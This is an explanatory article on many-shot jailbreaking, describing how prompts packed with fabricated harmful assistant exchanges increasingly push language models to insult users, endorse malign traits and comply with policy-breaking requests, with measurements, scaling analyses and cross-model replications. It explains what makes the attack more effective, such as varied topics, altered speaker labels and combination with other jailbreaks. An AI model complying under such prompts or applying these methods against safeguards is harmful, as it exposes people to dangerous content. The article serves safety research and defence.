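# Many-shot jailbreaking: how harmful compliance scales with the number of in-context examples

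## What many-shot jailbreaking is and how it is measured

A jailbreak is any technique for getting round a large language model's safeguards. In many-shot jailbreaking, a person fills the model's prompt with dozens or hundreds of invented exchanges, called "shots", in which an AI assistant shows behaviour the model's developers trained it to avoid. The person puts a real question at the end, and the model tends to answer it in the same manner. Anil, Durmus and colleagues named the method in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), a paper from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They found that resistance falls along a regular curve as the number of shots grows.

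### Probabilities over text

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. The *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) give the example prompt "The capital of Germany is", for which a model should put the highest probability on "Berlin", much less on "Bonn" and much less again on "Paris". To produce a reply, software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The same prompt can therefore produce different replies.

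The probability of a whole reply is a product, which Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, set out as the starting point of their tutorial:

P(reply | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

A reply of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has a probability of 0.01. This product becomes tiny for long replies, so researchers prefer the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which here is 0.7 + 1.6 + 2.3 = 4.6. The NLL falls as the reply becomes more likely, reaching zero when the probability is 1.

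Prompt and reply together must fit into the model's context window, the largest number of tokens it can take into account at once.

### How training produces refusal

Developers first pre-train a model by adjusting its weights, the numbers inside the network, until it predicts a vast body of documents well. Zeng and colleagues note that Meta's Llama 3 was pre-trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Pre-training produces a base model, which continues any text, including abusive text, roughly as similar text usually continues.

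Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, usually in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate good replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to score replies as those people would, and further training makes the assistant more likely to produce replies that score highly. When the good replies include refusals of harmful requests, and the people comparing replies prefer refusals, the assistant becomes more likely to refuse such requests.

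Post-training also gets the model used to a format. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) explain in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* that chat models receive text under labelled roles: "system" for authoritative instructions, "user" for the person's messages and "assistant" for the model's replies. In training, user text may well be rude or harmful, but assistant text usually shows the model following instructions within its limits. A long run of fake assistant replies that break those limits is therefore unusual input for a post-trained model.

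None of this reduces the probability of a harmful reply to exactly zero. The last step of the network's computation gives every token a positive probability, so every possible reply has some chance of appearing, even a random string of letters. We therefore learn almost nothing about a safety-trained model's dispositions from the fact that it *could* produce an insult. We learn more from how much the probability changes when the prompt changes.

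### Learning from examples in the prompt

In in-context learning, examples in a prompt change a model's behaviour, often considerably, without changing its weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* with GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. Given a few English words with their French translations, followed by a new English word, such a model can translate the new word. Performance on most of the tasks in the study improved as the number of examples grew.

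The word "learning" is used loosely here, because Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one it met in pre-training. The difference hardly matters to a user who wants a translation, but it matters a great deal for harmful behaviour. A model that recognises the behaviour must have kept some trace of it through safety training, while a model that learns it from the examples need not have.

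### The setup

Insulting the user is one of the behaviours that Anil and colleagues tested. They took 568 innocent questions that people had written to an assistant, on topics such as Cantonese opera or buying a guitar, and paired each with an abusive answer. Each prompt in this experiment is a series of these pairs, formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant, followed by one more innocent question. After one or two pairs, the model will probably answer politely, as its training would suggest. After a great many, it is likely to imitate the abusive answers, even though the prompt never tells it to.

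The same researchers ran two other kinds of test. One used yes-or-no questions from a personality questionnaire, with answers that express traits such as psychopathy. The other used requests that break AI companies' usage policies, with answers that comply.

Many-shot jailbreaking could not have got far before 2023 because context windows were too small. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens, enough for 10 to 100 short examples. At the start of 2023, windows were still about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, according to Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024). That May, Anthropic enlarged Claude's window from 9,000 tokens to 100,000, or around 75,000 words (*Introducing 100K Context Windows*, 2023). By November, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo took 128,000 tokens and Claude 2.1 took 200,000, according to the software developer Willison's blog (2023). A million-token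 window is now ordinary for a leading model, and Anthropic lists that size for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026.

The longest policy-breaking prompts that Anil and colleagues used held 205 shots and came to nearly 70,000 tokens, or about 340 tokens a shot. An early-2023 context window would have held about a dozen shots of that length. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) had already experimented at that smaller scale in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, where they weakened refusals with a handful of examples, a method they called "In-Context Attack". Rao and colleagues had proposed "few-shot hacking" earlier the same year.

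### Two measures of success

The more obvious measure is the harmful-response rate, which papers often call the attack success rate. Researchers have the model answer many final questions and calculate the share of answers that a judge, normally another language model, classes as harmful. Anil and colleagues gave Claude 2.0 about a dozen hand-labelled examples and had it sort answers into refusals and potentially harmful replies. On 2,000 further hand-labelled answers, it was right about 98 per cent of the time. That accuracy is good enough to distinguish a rate of 10 per cent from one of 60 per cent, but it is less adequate near zero, where a few misjudged refusals could account for all of a measured rate of 1 per cent.

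The second measure is the NLL of a fixed harmful response. Here the model generates nothing. Researchers choose the harmful answer beforehand, place it after the final question and read off the probability that the model gives to exactly those words. For *n* shots with questions q₁ to qₙ and answers a₁ to aₙ, and a final pair q\*, a\*, the quantity is

NLL = average of −log P(a\* | q₁, a₁, …, qₙ, aₙ, q\*)

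with the average running over many choices of shots and final pairs. It is also cheap to compute. A model's probabilities at any point depend only on the text before it, so a single pass through a long prompt yields a measurement for every answer in it: the first with no shots ahead of it, the second with one, and so on. The drawback is that the developer must expose the probabilities. Google DeepMind did not, and the team had to leave its models out.

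The main advantage of NLL is that it changes long before any harmful answer appears. If a few shots raise the probability of a harmful response from one in a million to one in ten thousand, a researcher who draws 200 samples at each stage will probably never see that response, but its NLL will fall measurably.

| Probability of the response | NLL | Expected appearances in 200 samples |
|---|---|---|
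| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 0.0002 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | 0.02 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 2 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.7 | 100 |

The added shots lower the harmful response's negative log-likelihood (NLL) from 13.8 to 9.2, which makes the response a hundred times more likely. It is still so rare that the researcher has a 98% chance of never seeing it in the samples, in which case the measured harmful-response rate is zero both before and after. A researcher who looked only at that rate would conclude that the shots had no effect.

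NLL also has weaknesses, and Ackerman and Panickssery call it a proxy. It measures the probability of one wording of a harmful answer, but a model can comply in many other words. It may fall because the model has matched the length and tone of the examples, even if a refusal is still by far the most likely reply. Averages can also mislead. Suppose the harmful answer to one question has a probability of one half, and the harmful answer to another has a probability of one in a million. The average probability is 25 per cent, but the average NLL is 7.3, which corresponds to a probability of less than one in a thousand. Because an average NLL cannot simply be converted into a rate of harmful answers, a careful study reports both.

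NLL figures also cannot be compared directly between studies. Anil and colleagues sum the NLL over all the tokens of an answer, so a 100-token insult in which every token has a probability of one third scores about 110, and a one-word answer with the same probability scores 1.1. Ackerman and Panickssery average over tokens, which would give 1.1 for both.

### Reading the curve

Most graphs in this field put the number of shots on the horizontal axis and NLL on the vertical, both on logarithmic scales. On such a scale equal distances stand for equal multiples: the step from 1 shot to 4 is as wide as the step from 64 to 256. A power law, in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another, appears on these axes as a straight line. If NLL = C × n^(−α), then

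log NLL = log C − α log n

and C sets the height of the line while the exponent α sets how steeply it falls. (The curve that researchers fit in practice has one further term, a floor, which belongs with the measurements in the next section.) Straightness alone is weak proof of a power law, since many other curves look nearly straight over a short range.

The intercept is the line's height at one shot, since a logarithmic axis has no zero. It reflects how unlikely the harmful response is with few or no examples, so a higher line means a safer model. The slope measures how fast the examples take effect. The three models below use invented numbers to illustrate the difference. The first has C = 16 and α = 0.5, the second has twice the intercept, and the third has half the slope.

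| Shots | NLL, first model | NLL, intercept doubled | NLL, slope halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 32 | 16 |
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 11.3 |
| 16 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 64 | 2 | 4 | 5.7 |
| 256 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

An NLL of 1 corresponds to a probability of 37 per cent. The first model reaches that point at 256 shots. The second has double the intercept, which moves the whole line up, so it needs 1,024 shots. The third starts out no safer than the first, but its slope is half as steep, so it needs 65,536. With a slope of zero, the line would be flat and no number of shots would be enough. This is why researchers so often test whether a given kind of training lifts the line or flattens it.

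### Priors, evidence and the question at issue

One way to think about these curves is through the theory of how evidence should change a belief. A commuter might think there is a 1 per cent chance that the bus company has changed its timetable. This is the prior, the probability before any evidence comes in. The bus was late one day in five under the old timetable and would be late four days in five under the new one. Each late bus is therefore four times as likely if the timetable has changed, so it multiplies the odds of a change by four. The odds start at 1 to 99 and rise to 64 to 99 after three late buses. After four they are 256 to 99, so a change is now more likely than not.

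The calculation is simpler in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The commuter starts at −4.6, and every late bus adds 1.4. When the total passes zero, the commuter thinks the claim is more likely true than false. If the prior had been 1 in 10,000, a hundred times smaller, the starting point would have been −9.2 and reaching that point would have taken seven late buses, only three more. This assumes that the late buses are independent evidence. If one week of roadworks delayed them all, adding 1.4 for each would overstate the evidence.

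Wei and colleagues apply the same reasoning to language models. They treat a model as a mixture of two ways of writing, one harmful and one safe, with a small prior weight on the harmful one that safety training makes smaller. Each harmful example in the prompt is evidence for the harmful way, and the crossover point is the number of shots at which the demonstrated behaviour becomes more likely than not. On this account, training that makes the prior weight a hundred times smaller raises the crossover point by a fixed number of shots, so a prompt with enough examples can still produce the harmful behaviour.

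The question behind all the research that follows is whether safety training removes a real model's disposition to harmful behaviour or only makes that behaviour unlikely until the prompt supplies enough evidence for it. Rising compliance cannot settle this by itself, because a model might learn to produce insults from two hundred examples just as it would learn an invented code, even if safety training had removed the original disposition.

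## Measurements on deployed models: how compliance rises with the number of examples

Anthropic published the first measurements, by Anil and colleagues, on 2 April 2024, after privately warning other AI developers about the vulnerability. The team tested five models from 2023: Anthropic's Claude 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 (the version with 70 billion weights) and the much smaller Mistral 7B, from the French company Mistral. Far stronger models have since replaced all five, but later researchers still compare their curves with the 2024 results.

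### The tests and the headline rates

Anil and colleagues ran all three kinds of test on Claude 2.0. To produce the policy-breaking requests, they used a model that follows instructions but has no training in refusal. It generated about 2,500 requests in each of four categories: violent or hateful content, deception, discrimination, and illegal or regulated goods. The researchers checked 200 from each category by hand. They sorted Claude's replies with their refusal classifier. In the insult test, they used Claude 2.0 itself to judge whether a reply contained anything rude, mean or irreverent.

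The yes-or-no personality questions covered five tendencies: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, a belief that the ends justify the means, and a drive to acquire resources. By about 128 shots, Claude 2.0 gave the malign answer nearly 100 per cent of the time, and so did the other four models on the psychopathy questions.

That comparison is the main evidence that the effect occurs in models from different companies. It shows that examples can reverse a trained tendency in GPT-4. But a "yes" to a question about psychopathy contains no dangerous information, so we can't infer from it how many shots GPT-4 would have needed before it helped with a crime. For policy-breaking requests, the 2024 figures come only from Claude 2.0.

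The number of shots needed varied greatly by behaviour. Claude 2.0 insulted the user in more than half of its replies after around 8 shots, and in more than 90 per cent after 256. For policy-breaking requests, 8 shots had almost no effect. At 205 shots, the longest prompts in that test, the harmful-response rate was between 39 and 73 per cent, depending on the category.

### The law for negative log-likelihood

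Anil and colleagues found one formula that described all these tests. It concerns the NLL of a fixed harmful answer:

expected NLL = C × n^(−α) + K

"Expected" means averaged over many choices of shots and final questions, and *n* is the number of shots. The other symbols work as follows.

- C is the part of the NLL that examples can remove. With one shot the NLL is C + K.
- α, the slope, sets how fast that part shrinks. Each doubling of the shots multiplies it by 2^(−α), so an α of 0.5 leaves 71 per cent of it and an α of 1 leaves half.
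- K is the floor, the NLL that remains however many shots the prompt contains.

The floor, K, depends a lot on the kind of answer. When the answer is a single "yes" or "no", a model can become almost certain of it, so K can be close to zero. The team's graph of the personality answers has a scale from 10 down to 0.001. A long answer can be worded in countless ways, and a model cannot learn from any number of examples which wording the researchers picked. The NLLs of the policy-breaking answers stay between roughly 400 and 560.

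The invented numbers below illustrate both cases, with α = 0.5 throughout. The one-word answer has C = 8 and K = 0, and the long answer has C = 80 and K = 400.

| Shots | NLL, one-word answer | Probability of that word | NLL, long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.03% | 480 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.8% | 440 |
| 16 | 2 | 13.5% | 420 |
| 64 | 1 | 36.8% | 410 |
| 256 | 0.5 | 60.7% | 405 |

On logarithmic axes, the one-word answer gives a straight line, while the long answer gives a curve that flattens towards an NLL of 400. The long answer's NLL falls by only 16 per cent, so the slope looks shallow even though the shots have removed 94 per cent of what they could. Judging α by eye from a graph of long answers is therefore risky.

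The formula also fits the first few shots poorly. Anil and colleagues describe all five models as entering the straight part of the line "with enough shots". They tried a modified curve for the earlier shots, which is discussed later with the mathematical accounts.

### Why the rate of harmful answers is not a power law

The power law describes NLL, not the share of harmful answers. A rate could not follow a rising power law for long, since it would eventually pass 100 per cent. The best-known summary of this result is slightly wrong because it says the attack's effectiveness "follows a power law", and many readers will take "effectiveness" to mean the share of harmful answers. That wording comes from the abstract by Anil and colleagues, and Anthropic's post for general readers uses similar words.

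In the third column of the table above, the probability rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches its ceiling, even though the NLL halves at every step. The probability forms an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of the number of shots.

The figures for deception in an appendix to Anil and colleagues' paper show most of such a curve. The crossover point is at log-odds of zero, a probability of 50%, and the counts are based on an assumed 256 answers at each length.

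| Shots | Harmful answers | Harmful-response rate | Log-odds | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.39% | −5.54 | |
| 8 | 3 | 1.17% | −4.43 | 1.1 |
| 16 | 15 | 5.86% | −2.78 | 1.7 |
| 32 | 47 | 18.36% | −1.49 | 1.3 |
| 64 | 94 | 36.72% | −0.54 | 0.9 |
| 128 | 131 | 51.17% | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| 205 | 186 | 72.66% | 0.98 | 1.4 |

If the rate followed a power law, each doubling of the shots would multiply it by the same factor. The factors from 4 shots to 128 are 3, 5, 3.1, 2 and 1.4, so it plainly does not. The log-odds behave much more regularly. They gain about 1.1 per doubling on average, and the largest departures from that are 1.7 and 0.6. A straight line that rises by about 1 per doubling passes within two standard errors of all seven points, so chance could account for the unevenness. (The last step, from 128 to 205, is only about two thirds of a doubling. The rise of 0.93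 over that step corresponds to 1.4 for a full one.)

Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7. When the compliance rate is low, it nearly equals the odds, so the early part of an S-curve can look like a power law.

The rates at 1, 2 and 4 shots are much less certain than the rest of the curve. The paper mentions samples of 512 for each category, but every rate in the appendix is a whole multiple of 1/256, so each rate is probably based on 256 answers. The rate at 1, 2 and 4 shots is 0.39 per cent, which would be one answer in 256 and is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.01 to about 2 per cent. Since the classifier made mistakes about 2 per cent of the time, even that one answer may have been a refusal.

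Because each doubling of the number of examples adds about the same amount to the log-odds, each extra example adds less as the prompt grows. Between 4 and 16 shots, twelve extra examples add 2.8 to the log-odds, or about 0.23 each. Between 128 and 205 shots, 77 extra examples add 0.93, or about 0.012 each, roughly a twentieth as much. In the example of the commuter and the late buses, by contrast, every late bus added the same 1.4 because each was independent evidence. Any account of the model as weighing evidence has to explain why later examples add less.

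The other three categories follow the same general course, though less neatly.

| Shots | Violent or hateful | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.39% | 0.78% | 0.00% |
| 16 | 0.00% | 1.95% | 0.39% |
| 32 | 3.91% | 8.20% | 11.72% |
| 64 | 13.67% | 33.20% | 31.25% |
| 128 | 28.91% | 64.45% | 39.84% |
| 205 | 39.06% | 67.58% | 57.42% |

Claude 2.0's compliance rate passed 50% between 64 and 128 shots for discrimination, and between 128 and 205 shots for illegal or regulated goods. It stayed below 50% for violent or hateful content. Anil and colleagues report no plateau, even with their longest prompts. This is accurate for three categories, but for discrimination the rate rose by only three percentage points after 128 shots. That is too little to distinguish from chance, so a plateau is possible there.

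The paper gives no error bars, on the grounds that the aim was to identify trends and that a fixed budget was better spent on several datasets than on one very precise result. It uses the same final questions at every prompt length, which removes a source of random variation. This makes comparisons along a curve more reliable, but it also makes the curve look smoother than it would with fresh questions at each point.

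### Changes of topic and format

The NLL lines for Claude 2.0 have similar slopes across the four harm categories, although the categories differ greatly in content. Examples may take effect at about the same rate in every category, with the categories differing mainly in how far the model starts from complying. The evidence for this is only moderate, because all four lines have a high floor, which would make even quite different values of α look alike.

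Anil and colleagues tested the effect of format more directly by repeating the insult experiment with different conversation labels. They swapped the user and assistant labels, translated them, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". These changes moved the intercept considerably but left the slope almost unchanged. If anything, the harmful answers became more likely, possibly because safety training had not covered such formats. On this evidence, the familiar format affects how unlikely an insult is at the outset, but not how quickly the model learns from examples.

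The researchers also measured how the model's internal activity changes when the speaker labels are unfamiliar. They first calculated the average difference between the activity at the user's label and at the assistant's label across 1,000 ordinary conversations. They then replaced the labels in other conversations with unrelated words, such as the names of fruit. Over the first few exchanges, the activity at each new label came to resemble the activity at the real label it replaced, which showed that the model could identify the speakers from the pattern alone.

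Changing the topic had a more varied effect. When the final questions were about deception, examples drawn only from the discrimination category failed, but examples drawn from every category except deception worked as well as examples about deception. For most other categories, examples from outside the topic were less effective than examples from within it, but the harmful-response rate still rose with their number.

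Variety therefore matters when the final question is on a different topic from the examples. This is plausibly because a narrow set of examples fits a narrow rule, such as answering one kind of question, while a varied set fits only the general rule of answering everything. The success of varied examples also suggests that the model does more than copy their content, since they contained nothing about the subject of the final question.

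Anil and colleagues also found that combining the examples with other known jailbreaks can reduce the number of shots needed for a given effect.

### A check on a public benchmark

Most of these experiments used Anthropic's own questions, models and code, which outsiders could not inspect. Partly for that reason, a separate group within the team repeated the work with its own code on HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests for comparing jailbreaks. Anil and colleagues call this an unofficial replication attempt.

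The group used HarmBench's 200 standard requests, which cover areas such as cybercrime, harassment and misinformation, and again tested Claude 2.0, one of the most resistant models on the benchmark at the time. OpenAI's GPT-4 graded the answers. Its grades had matched the benchmark's own labels on 91 per cent of 200,000 earlier samples.

With 128 shots, 31 per cent of the attempts succeeded. HarmBench had reported 2 per cent for the best earlier method on this model, PAIR, an automated technique that uses another language model to write the prompts. Direct requests had never succeeded. The difference is too large to depend on the details of the judge.

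The 31 per cent is near the bottom of the range for 128 shots in the main experiment, where the four categories lay between 29 and 64 per cent. One cause may be that the examples came from HarmBench itself, which has few requests for some kinds of harm. Those kinds therefore contributed few examples to the prompts. They also had the lowest success rates, and the researchers warn against treating a low rate for them as a sign of resistance.

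### Harmless tasks follow the same kind of curve

If many-shot jailbreaking were a peculiar flaw in safety training, its power law might be peculiar too. Anil and colleagues tested this by measuring how examples help with six tasks that have nothing to do with harm:

- LogiQA, which poses problems in logical reasoning
- TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions
- Winogrande, where the model must work out what a pronoun refers to
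- TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz
- CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge
- CREAK, which asks whether claims about people and things are true.

In each case the NLL of the correct answer fell roughly as a power law in the number of examples. The researchers take this as some evidence that many-shot jailbreaking uses the same mechanism as ordinary in-context learning. If so, developers may find it hard to prevent the jailbreak without also impairing the model's ability to learn from examples, which users rely on.

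The evidence is suggestive, but different mechanisms can produce curves of the same shape. The curves also come from different models, the harmless ones from the base model Anthropic used to make Claude 2.0 and the harmful ones from the finished assistant. The result still shows that power laws are not specific to harmful behaviour, so their appearance in jailbreaking requires no special explanation.

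### Replications on other models

Independent replication matters because Anthropic released neither code nor data for the original experiments. Several groups have found the same pattern in models that anyone can download.

Ackerman and Panickssery reproduced the falling NLL on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta. (Panickssery had also worked on the original study, so this replication is not fully independent.) They used an insult test and three sets of harmful requests, with 100 final questions in each, and two language models judged every answer. The table shows the share of answers that the judges called inappropriate before any attempt to make the model more resistant, with a range where the judges disagreed.

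| Test | No shots | 4 shots | Longest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 2% | 42% | 96–97% (48 shots) |
| Harmful requests, set 1 | 5–8% | 4–7% | 44–46% (48 shots) |
| Harmful requests, set 2 | 1% | 6–7% | 29% (48 shots) |
| Harmful requests, set 3 | 1–2% | 3% | 21–22% (28 shots) |

As with Claude 2.0, the model began insulting the user after relatively few examples but needed many more before it complied with harmful requests. The insult test also shows that the slope alone can be misleading. Each doubling of the number of examples lowered the average NLL per token by at most 3 per cent, yet the model went from almost never insulting the user to almost always doing so. For a whole insult with an NLL of 130, about the size Anil and colleagues recorded, a 3 per cent fall is 3.9, which makes the exact wording about 50 times as likely.

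Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, widened the range of models to seven from the Llama and Gemma families, with between 1 billion and 405 billion weights. For each model and dataset, they built 50 prompts long enough to fill the context window and recorded the probability of the relevant part of each response. The datasets included three personality tests, two reasoning tests, and a new set of harmful requests based on HarmBench. Many of the models performed worse near the end of their context windows, so the team discarded the last tenth of the data. A fitted curve may therefore describe a model's learning correctly and still fail when extended to prompts long enough that the model itself performs worse.

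The power law fit some of these models much better than others. Its typical error was about 7 per cent of the average probability for Llama 3.1 8B and 29 per cent for Gemma 2B. Three rival curves fit about equally well overall, and most of the differences between them were not statistically significant. The results from Arora and colleagues therefore support a regular effect of examples more firmly than they support the exact formula.

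The S-shape is clearest in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2026), where Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues repeated the personality experiments on Llama 3.1 (two sizes), Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They tested 25 prompt lengths, from 0 to 128 examples, with 100 random sequences of examples at each length. The answer that fitted the personality was "yes" for half of the questions and "no" for the other half, so a model could not succeed by always saying "yes" and had to pick up the trait.

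The probability of the matching answer changed slowly at first, then rose quickly, then levelled off. The turning point was typically near one half. Moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning, which the researchers did not class as necessarily harmful, produced the same kind of curve as psychopathy. The researchers had chosen traits that they expected models to adopt almost fully within 128 examples, so the results show the shape of a complete curve but not how often curves are complete. Claude 2.0's rate of compliance with policy-breaking requests, for example, stayed well below 100 per cent.

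When a prompt contains hundreds of harmful exchanges, a confused model may repeat parts of them, and a judge that checks only for harmful content may count the repetition as compliance. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) raises this problem and uses a score that measures how far an answer serves the actual request. On HarmBench, with 0 to 256 shots, the unmodified models' scores still rose with the number of shots, as expected, so repetition alone is unlikely to explain the effect.

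*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) describes how harmful examples shift the model's internal representation of the final question away from the region associated with refusal. The size of the shift depends on the number of examples. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) tested seven models that accept images as well as text, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5. The harmful-response rate rose with the number of harmful examples on all seven.

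## Comparisons across model sizes: are larger models more susceptible?

Anil and colleagues reported in 2024 that many-shot jailbreaking is often more effective on larger models. They called this worrying because the problem would then grow as developers build larger models. Later experiments on open models had more mixed results, and some of the results in the 2024 paper are hard to reconcile with each other.

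### The Claude 2.0 family

The claim that larger models are more susceptible comes from tests on five models in the Claude 2.0 family. Anthropic did not give their parameter counts, labeling them only "tiny", "small", "medium", "large" and "huge". All five had been pre-trained and then trained with reinforcement learning. For each model, the team fitted a power law relating the negative log-likelihood of harmful answers to the number of in-context examples, or shots. Larger models tended to need fewer shots to reach a given probability of a harmful answer, and their power laws had steeper slopes.

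Because one company trained all five models as a family, this comparison has fewer confounding differences than most, but the evidence is limited. The model sizes are given only as labels, and "huge" could be ten times the size of "tiny" or a thousand times, so an outsider can't work out how quickly the slope changes with size. The NLLs on the graph run from about 0.1 to a little over 1, whereas a whole insult scores more than 100 on the same measure, so the test almost certainly used one-word answers, probably to the personality questions. The paper refers readers to an appendix for results on insults, but that appendix contains psychopathy results for an older set of models. The published evidence for steeper slopes in larger models therefore seems to come from yes-or-no answers, and it may not carry over to long answers that help with a crime.

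### A formula in which size does not change the slope

The older models had up to 52 billion parameters. For these, Anil and colleagues tried to predict the NLL from the number of shots, *n*, and the number of parameters, *N*, in a single formula:

NLL(n, N) = Cₙ × (1 + n/n_c)^(−αₙ) + C_N × (1 + N/N_c)^(−α_N)

The first term depends only on the number of shots. It is the modified power law mentioned earlier, which stays finite at zero shots. The second term depends only on model size and replaces the floor, K. The remaining six symbols are constants fitted to the data. Since αₙ is the same for every model, extra shots lower the NLL by the same amount whatever the model's size.

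This joint law accurately fitted results on TruthfulQA and on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems, but it did not hold for the psychopathy questions, the only one of the three tests that measured harmful behaviour. The evidence that the slope does not depend on model size therefore comes from harmless tasks. The paper does not describe how the law failed on the psychopathy questions, so the failure alone does not show that the slope changed with size.

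The joint law predicts that a model ten times larger has an NLL lower by a fixed amount at every number of shots. The Claude 2.0 result predicts that the ratio between the smaller model's NLL and the larger model's grows with the number of shots. That result doesn't include a formula for size, so the numbers below are invented. In the two "steeper slope" columns, the smaller model has a slope of 0.4, the larger has 0.5, and neither has a floor. In the two "joint law" columns, both models have a slope of 0.5, and the tenfold increase in size lowers the floor from 2 to 1.

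| Shots | Steeper slope: smaller model | Steeper slope: larger model | Joint law: smaller model | Joint law: larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 15 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 63 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 255 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Under both accounts, the larger model needs fewer shots to reach a given NLL. With the joint law, for example, the larger model reaches an NLL of 3 after 15 shots and the smaller model after 63. We therefore can't use the finding that larger models need fewer shots to decide which account is right.

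The slopes are also harder to compare than they look. Over 255 shots, the joint law takes the smaller model's NLL from 10 to 2.5, a factor of 4, and the larger model's from 9 to 1.5, a factor of 6. The larger model's line therefore looks steeper on logarithmic axes, even though αₙ is the same for both. Fitting a power law without a floor would give a larger exponent for the larger model. This may explain some of the disagreement within the paper, but Anil and colleagues do not state whether their fits for the Claude 2.0 family included a floor.

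### How size affects learning from ordinary text

Researchers had already seen the same ambiguity in ordinary text, where a model predicts a token better when more text comes before it. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reports that a token's NLL falls roughly as a power law in its position, and that larger models improve more quickly over the early tokens. *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models* (2023), which adapted Llama 2 to longer prompts, fitted a power law plus a constant and found that larger models had a larger exponent.

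*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), however, reports a gain from context that hardly varied with model size. The average NLL was about 0.4 lower at the 500th token than at the 50th in small and large models alike. According to a footnote, an equal gain may count for more in a stronger model, which has already made the easy improvements. Ratios also make an equal gain look larger in a stronger model, because its loss is lower to begin with. A fall from 4.0 to 3.6 is 10 per cent, while a fall from 2.0 to 1.6 is 20 per cent and looks about twice as steep on a logarithmic axis. Larger models seem to make better use of context, but how much better depends on whether researchers compare differences or ratios.

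### Qwen and Llama point in opposite directions

The most direct test on newer models comes from Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, who measured harmful-response rates in two open families, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. They used 50 harmful requests and repeated each test with five random orderings of the examples. These are the rates when the prompt also contained an ordinary instruction to be a helpful chatbot:

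| Model | 128 shots | 256 shots | 512 shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 10% | 92% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2% | 0% | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0% | 0.5% | 4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6% | 4% | 78% |

At 512 shots, the largest model was the safest in the Qwen family but the least safe in the Llama family. This pattern largely held when Kim and colleagues drew all the examples from a single topic, repeated the test for six topics, and added a role-play instruction designed to weaken refusals. With the context window full, Qwen 2.5 72B complied with at most 8 per cent of requests on any topic, compared with 46 to 96 per cent for the 7B model. Llama 3.1 70B complied with 43 to 100 per cent, compared with at most 2 per cent for the 8B model. Kim and colleagues describe a trade-off between capability and safety, based on other tests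 in which the larger Llama models did worse, but their Qwen results show the opposite.

These figures probably do not measure the speed of learning. Almost all the compliance appears between 256 and 512 shots, and 512 shots fill a window of about 128,000 tokens. Over that doubling, the log-odds of a harmful answer rise by 4.4 for Llama 3.1 70B and 4.6 for Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with about 1.1 per doubling for Claude 2.0 in the deception test. A jump four times as large at the end of the window suggests that something else breaks down there. Models differ in how much of their advertised window they can use reliably. If that varies with size, a comparison at full length cannot separate it from susceptibility to the examples.

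The rates are also hard to compare with those from other studies because Kim and colleagues excluded every request that the models would answer without examples, leaving only those the models refuse most firmly.

The answer also depends on how susceptibility is measured. As the number of shots grew, Llama 3.1 8B's NLL for harmful answers fell steadily, but its rate of harmful answers stayed close to zero at most prompt lengths. The Claude 2.0 comparison rests on NLL, so the larger models' steeper slopes don't necessarily mean that they would have produced more harmful answers at any prompt length that fit in their context windows.

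### Safety training at different sizes

Post-training is the hardest confound to control, because developers rarely disclose how they trained each model in a family. Kim and colleagues note that Meta trained Llama 3.1 specifically to resist many-shot jailbreaking. If that training worked better on the 8B model than on the 70B one, that difference alone could produce the Llama pattern, even if both models learn from examples equally fast.

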